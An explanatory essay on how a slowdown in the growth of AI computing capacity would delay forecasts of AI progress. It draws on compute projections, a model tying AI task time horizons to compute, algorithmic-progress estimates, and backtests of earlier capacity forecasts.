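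In Dean's *Compute Forecast* of April 2025, the hardware projection for the AI 2027 scenario, chips improve 1.35-fold a year and production grows 1.65-fold, which together bring the world's AI capacity to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The leading company's share grows 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute grows 3.4-fold. After 2027, Dean expects limits on making silicon wafers to slow the growth of production to 1.25-fold a year. Chips still improve at the old rate, so purchases of capacity grow 1.69-fold a year, and growth slows but stays far above zero.

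The AI Futures Project has since cut its forecast for 2030 from 435 GW to about 300 GW. The delay caused by this 31 percent shortfall depends on how fast capacity is growing when it occurs. If power grows 2.2-fold a year, as it does today, the delay is less than six months. On Europe 2031's curve, extended past 2031, the world would reach 435 GW a little over two years late.

### A model in which progress follows compute

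Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the question most directly in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast AI models' time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model has two equations:

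time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is compute for experiments and A is the efficiency of algorithms. In the first equation, performance depends on effective compute. In the second, λ measures how strongly experiments improve algorithms, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms get better. After a period of adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute.

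If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, both sources of progress grow in proportion to the total. The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute have both grown at steady rates, from which Whitfill and colleagues derive that F is a power law. The time horizon's growth is then proportional to compute growth when both are measured as logarithms. On this logarithmic scale, half of 3.3-fold growth is 1.8-fold growth, because 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 3.3.

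The two lines for OpenAI have nearly the same slope, so a doubling of compute has gone with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio held, slower growth in compute would have these effects:

| Annual growth in research compute | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| 25% | 3.1 years |
| 5% | 14 years |

Whitfill and colleagues modeled a less extreme slowdown using OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute grows at about the old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that speed per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to come after the slowdown.

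As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since models in one family share nearly the same algorithms. A power law fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, and on average ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship flattened slightly for the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Two families are weak evidence for a law that has to hold beyond 2030, and the flattening suggests that the basic version understates the delays.

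Recent progress has also been faster than the model implies. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Under strict proportionality, that growth would give a doubling time of about six months, but the AI Futures Project put the recent figure at about four months. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, thought the most likely reason was that companies had changed how they use compute by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Companies cannot repeat that expansion once reinforcement learning makes up most of training.

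### Why training compute can outgrow the stock

No developer can use more chips than exist, but one that starts with a small share can grow faster than the total for years. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock 3.3-fold, a developer with a tenth of the stock would need all of it after:

ln(10) / ln(5 / 3.3) ≈ 5.5 years

OpenAI was almost exactly in that position at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 11 percent of the 16 million then in operation. Anthropic used 1.19 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Together the five used about 38 percent, although the estimates have wide ranges, such as 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind.

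The table gives the time from December 2025 until these companies would need the whole stock if they kept quadrupling their computing power every year.

| Annual growth of the stock | OpenAI and Anthropic | All five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 8.8 years | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | 5.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.6-fold | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.25-fold | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |

Leading developers would have to slow down earlier, because other users would bid for the same chips. Even so, the table shows that they could maintain their pace for a year or more after growth in the stock slowed, by taking a larger share of it. Their growth would then drop quickly to that of the stock. A forecaster who watched only the largest training runs would notice the slowdown late.

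Developers could also make training runs larger by reallocating chips they already have. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, and final training runs take only part of the research half. Whitfill and colleagues assumed in one calculation that training takes a tenth of research compute. A company in that position could make a single run ten times larger without new chips if it paused its experiments during the run. That increase equals 20 months of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

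Customer demand, however, is shifting spending toward running models. S&P Global expects infrastructure revenue from running models to grow by 39 percent a year to 2030, compared with 21 percent for training. Training's share of the combined revenue would fall from 56 to 39 percent, so total training compute would grow more slowly than the stock of computing capacity, even if the compute used in the largest runs did not.

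### Why the cause of a slowdown matters

Growth of 5 percent affects a forecast differently depending on whether chips have stopped getting cheaper, buyers have cut their budgets, or extra computing has become less useful.

If computing stops getting cheaper, every later milestone will cost more. If a training run costs $1 billion today, one a thousand times larger in ten years would cost about $19 billion if speed per dollar kept growing by 49 percent a year (a 54-fold rise over the decade), but $1 trillion if speed per dollar stayed the same. More investment can make up some of the lost time, but costs will stay high until someone finds a cheaper way to make chips.

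A fall in spending does less lasting damage. Suppose budgets for AI chips halve for one year, instead of growing by 70 percent, and then grow by 70 percent a year again. Spending stays at less than a third of what it would have been. But purchases of capacity had been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the fall delays them by only 16 months, and the delay could shrink if investors regained their confidence.

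If companies buy fewer chips because larger models are hardly better than smaller ones, the link between compute and progress has weakened, and a later surge in capacity would bring less progress than before. The forecaster then has to revise the assumed link as well as the predicted date. It also matters whose returns have fallen. After 2007, households had less reason to buy faster PCs, which slowed the growth of the world's total capacity but was little evidence about the value of a larger AI training run.

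### Could better algorithms make up the difference?

The simplest objection to these delay estimates is that software would keep improving. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have made training compute about 3.5 times more effective each year, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 37. At the central rate, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 2.8 years if hardware also grows 3.3-fold a year. The table shows what happens if hardware growth slows.

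| Annual growth in compute | Years to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, if algorithms keep their pace | If algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 4.7 | 15 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 69 |

The assumption that makes the most difference in these forecasts is how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the wait would less than double even if hardware growth almost stopped. If their progress depends on compute as much as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the wait would be 25 times as long.

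Algorithmic progress may depend on compute because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and an improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Fixed compute would not stop this work at once. If E is constant and β is 1, for instance, the second equation gives the same absolute gain in efficiency every year, so algorithms would become about 7 times as efficient in five years, compared with 525 times at the old pace.

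*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's study of the time horizon, predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat and that companies will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. That investment would go mostly into researchers, whom Whitfill and colleagues include in one version of their model. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

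Their estimates for that version also show how much labour it would take to replace compute completely. The growth of effective compute, in logarithms, is:

training compute + 0.95 × (0.33 × experiment compute + 0.67 × labour)

With compute growing 3.3-fold and staff 1.6-fold, this comes to 1.87 a year. If compute stops growing, labour has to supply all of it:

1.87 / (0.95 × 0.67) = 2.9

That is growth of about 19-fold a year. No company can hire that fast, but it might reach that rate with AI researchers, whose number and skill can both rise quickly. Those researchers also run on chips, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could add more researchers only by making them more efficient or by taking chips from training and experiments. The equation also assumes that labour can always replace experiments, which is optimistic when there is a lot of labour and little compute.

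Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI researchers keep accelerating progress without additional hardware. The AI Futures Project allows for one. In 38 percent of its December 2025 simulations, AI's improving judgement about which experiments to run was enough by itself to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last, so maintaining the pace of progress still required more compute.

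New evidence came from inside Anthropic in November 2026, when METR found that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the strict version of the compute-only model. But Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly throughout, so the finding does not show what its AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and what Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes as the most important evidence.

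### Would a slowdown come in time to matter?

The METR report led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts much earlier. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates between November 2027 and January 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both sets of forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

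The expected limits on compute mostly come later:

| Event | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 |
| Wafer supply starts to slow chip production (Dean) | after 2027 |
| Five leading developers would need the whole stock, at fourfold growth | 2028–29 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic alone would need it | 2029–31 |
| Growth in AI power falls to 1.25-fold (Europe 2031) | 2031 |

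If the November forecast is right, a slowdown around 2030 would come too late to delay the automation of AI research. It could still affect how fast AI improves afterwards, since in many of the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from automated research to superintelligence requires further increases in compute.

An immediate slowdown would matter more. Suppose compute growth had halved in November 2026, when a superhuman researcher was forecast to be 13 months away. If the pace of progress is strictly proportional to compute growth, the remaining wait would double, moving the researcher's arrival from the end of 2027 to the start of 2029. The delay would be shorter if AI is already doing much of the work of improving algorithms, as Lifland and colleagues believe.

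Other observers expect the milestone later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and says it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. For someone who expects the milestone in the 2030s, the limits in the table arrive first, so the growth of compute becomes one of the main things to forecast correctly.

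### How earlier forecasts held up

Extending AI Impacts' range for the end of 2015 by ten years provides a simple backtest:

| Assumed annual growth | Capacity at the end of 2025 (operations per second) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 25% | 1.9 × 10^21 to 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 86% | 9.9 × 10^22 to 7.4 × 10^23 |

By then companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Together, that many H100s can perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, 2 × 10^22 on 16-bit numbers and 1.3 × 10^21 on ordinary 32-bit numbers.

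The zero-growth projection is too low in every number format. The 32-bit speed of AI chips alone nearly reaches the top of the projection's range, and AI Impacts' own estimate for graphics chips in early 2023, 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is well above that range. The 25 percent growth projection is reasonably accurate for 32-bit arithmetic, but AI chips alone exceed it in the smaller formats that AI developers use.

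The 86 percent projection looks too high, though this is less clear than it appears from the table. Its lower end is 2.5 times the 8-bit capacity of the AI chips, but that comparison leaves out phones and PCs, many of which now have circuits for 8-bit arithmetic. Five billion of them averaging 12 trillion operations per second would make up the difference. The backtest also checks the starting estimate and the growth rate together, so if capacity in 2015 was higher than AI Impacts estimated, growth since then has been slower.

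Omdia's forecast, which included a slowdown, was much less accurate. Omdia later put AI chip sales for 2025 at $207 billion, 37 percent more than the $151 billion it had forecast for 2029.

Dean's forecast has held up better. It projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the actual 20 million, and 40 million for the end of 2026, when the stock is on course for about 53 million. But it projected that the 2025 stock would need only 15 GW, half of Epoch AI's estimate, because Dean assumed about 750 watts per H100-equivalent and the true figure is nearer 1,500. If the newer forecast uses the higher figure, the later cut from 435 to 300 GW may therefore represent a much larger cut in computing operations.

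### How much weight to give a break in the trend

If growth might slow, it is better to forecast the fast and slow cases separately and estimate how likely the slowdown is to come before the milestone. Averaging the two growth rates produces a date that fits neither case.

Suppose that capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, with a 10 percent chance each year that growth drops permanently to 25 percent.

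| Increase needed | Wait with no break | Chance that a break comes first | Median wait | One chance in ten of waiting longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.4 years | 22% | 2.4 years | 7 years |
| Hundredfold | 4.8 years | 40% | 4.8 years | 17 years |
| Thousandfold | 7.2 years | 53% | 9.4 years | 28 years |

The possibility of a slowdown hardly moves a forecast's median, but it adds a long tail of late dates, so reporting only the median hides most of the effect. Lifland's August forecast for automated coding has this shape, with a median of January 2030 and a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

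For the chance of a break, the AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. One way to make this precise is:

chance of lasting t more years = age / (age + t)

If the current boom in AI chips began in 2022, it is about five years old, and the rule gives it a 41 percent chance of lasting another 7.2 years, the time a thousandfold increase needs. That is close to the 47 percent in the table. For the 21 years of growth that Hilbert and López measured, the rule would have given a 28 percent chance of a break between 2007 and 2015, so a slowdown in those years should not have been a great surprise.

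The rule doesn't predict how far growth will fall. When growth slowed after 2007, it probably fell to between 25 and 60 percent a year, and most published forecasts for AI capacity around 2030 imply faster growth than that. Growth would fall to near zero only if both spending and speed per dollar stalled, so this outcome should get only a small part of the probability of a break.

A low estimate of growth should raise that probability by less than its size suggests, because an error in either endpoint could have produced it. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5 percent belief in near-zero growth, and thinks that an estimate like AI Impacts' would appear 80 percent of the time if growth had really stopped and 30 percent of the time if it had not:

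(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 12%

A second low estimate would raise the figure to 27 percent, but only if its errors were independent of the first estimate's errors. An estimate that used the same price per FLOP/s or the same 2007 starting point would raise it much less.
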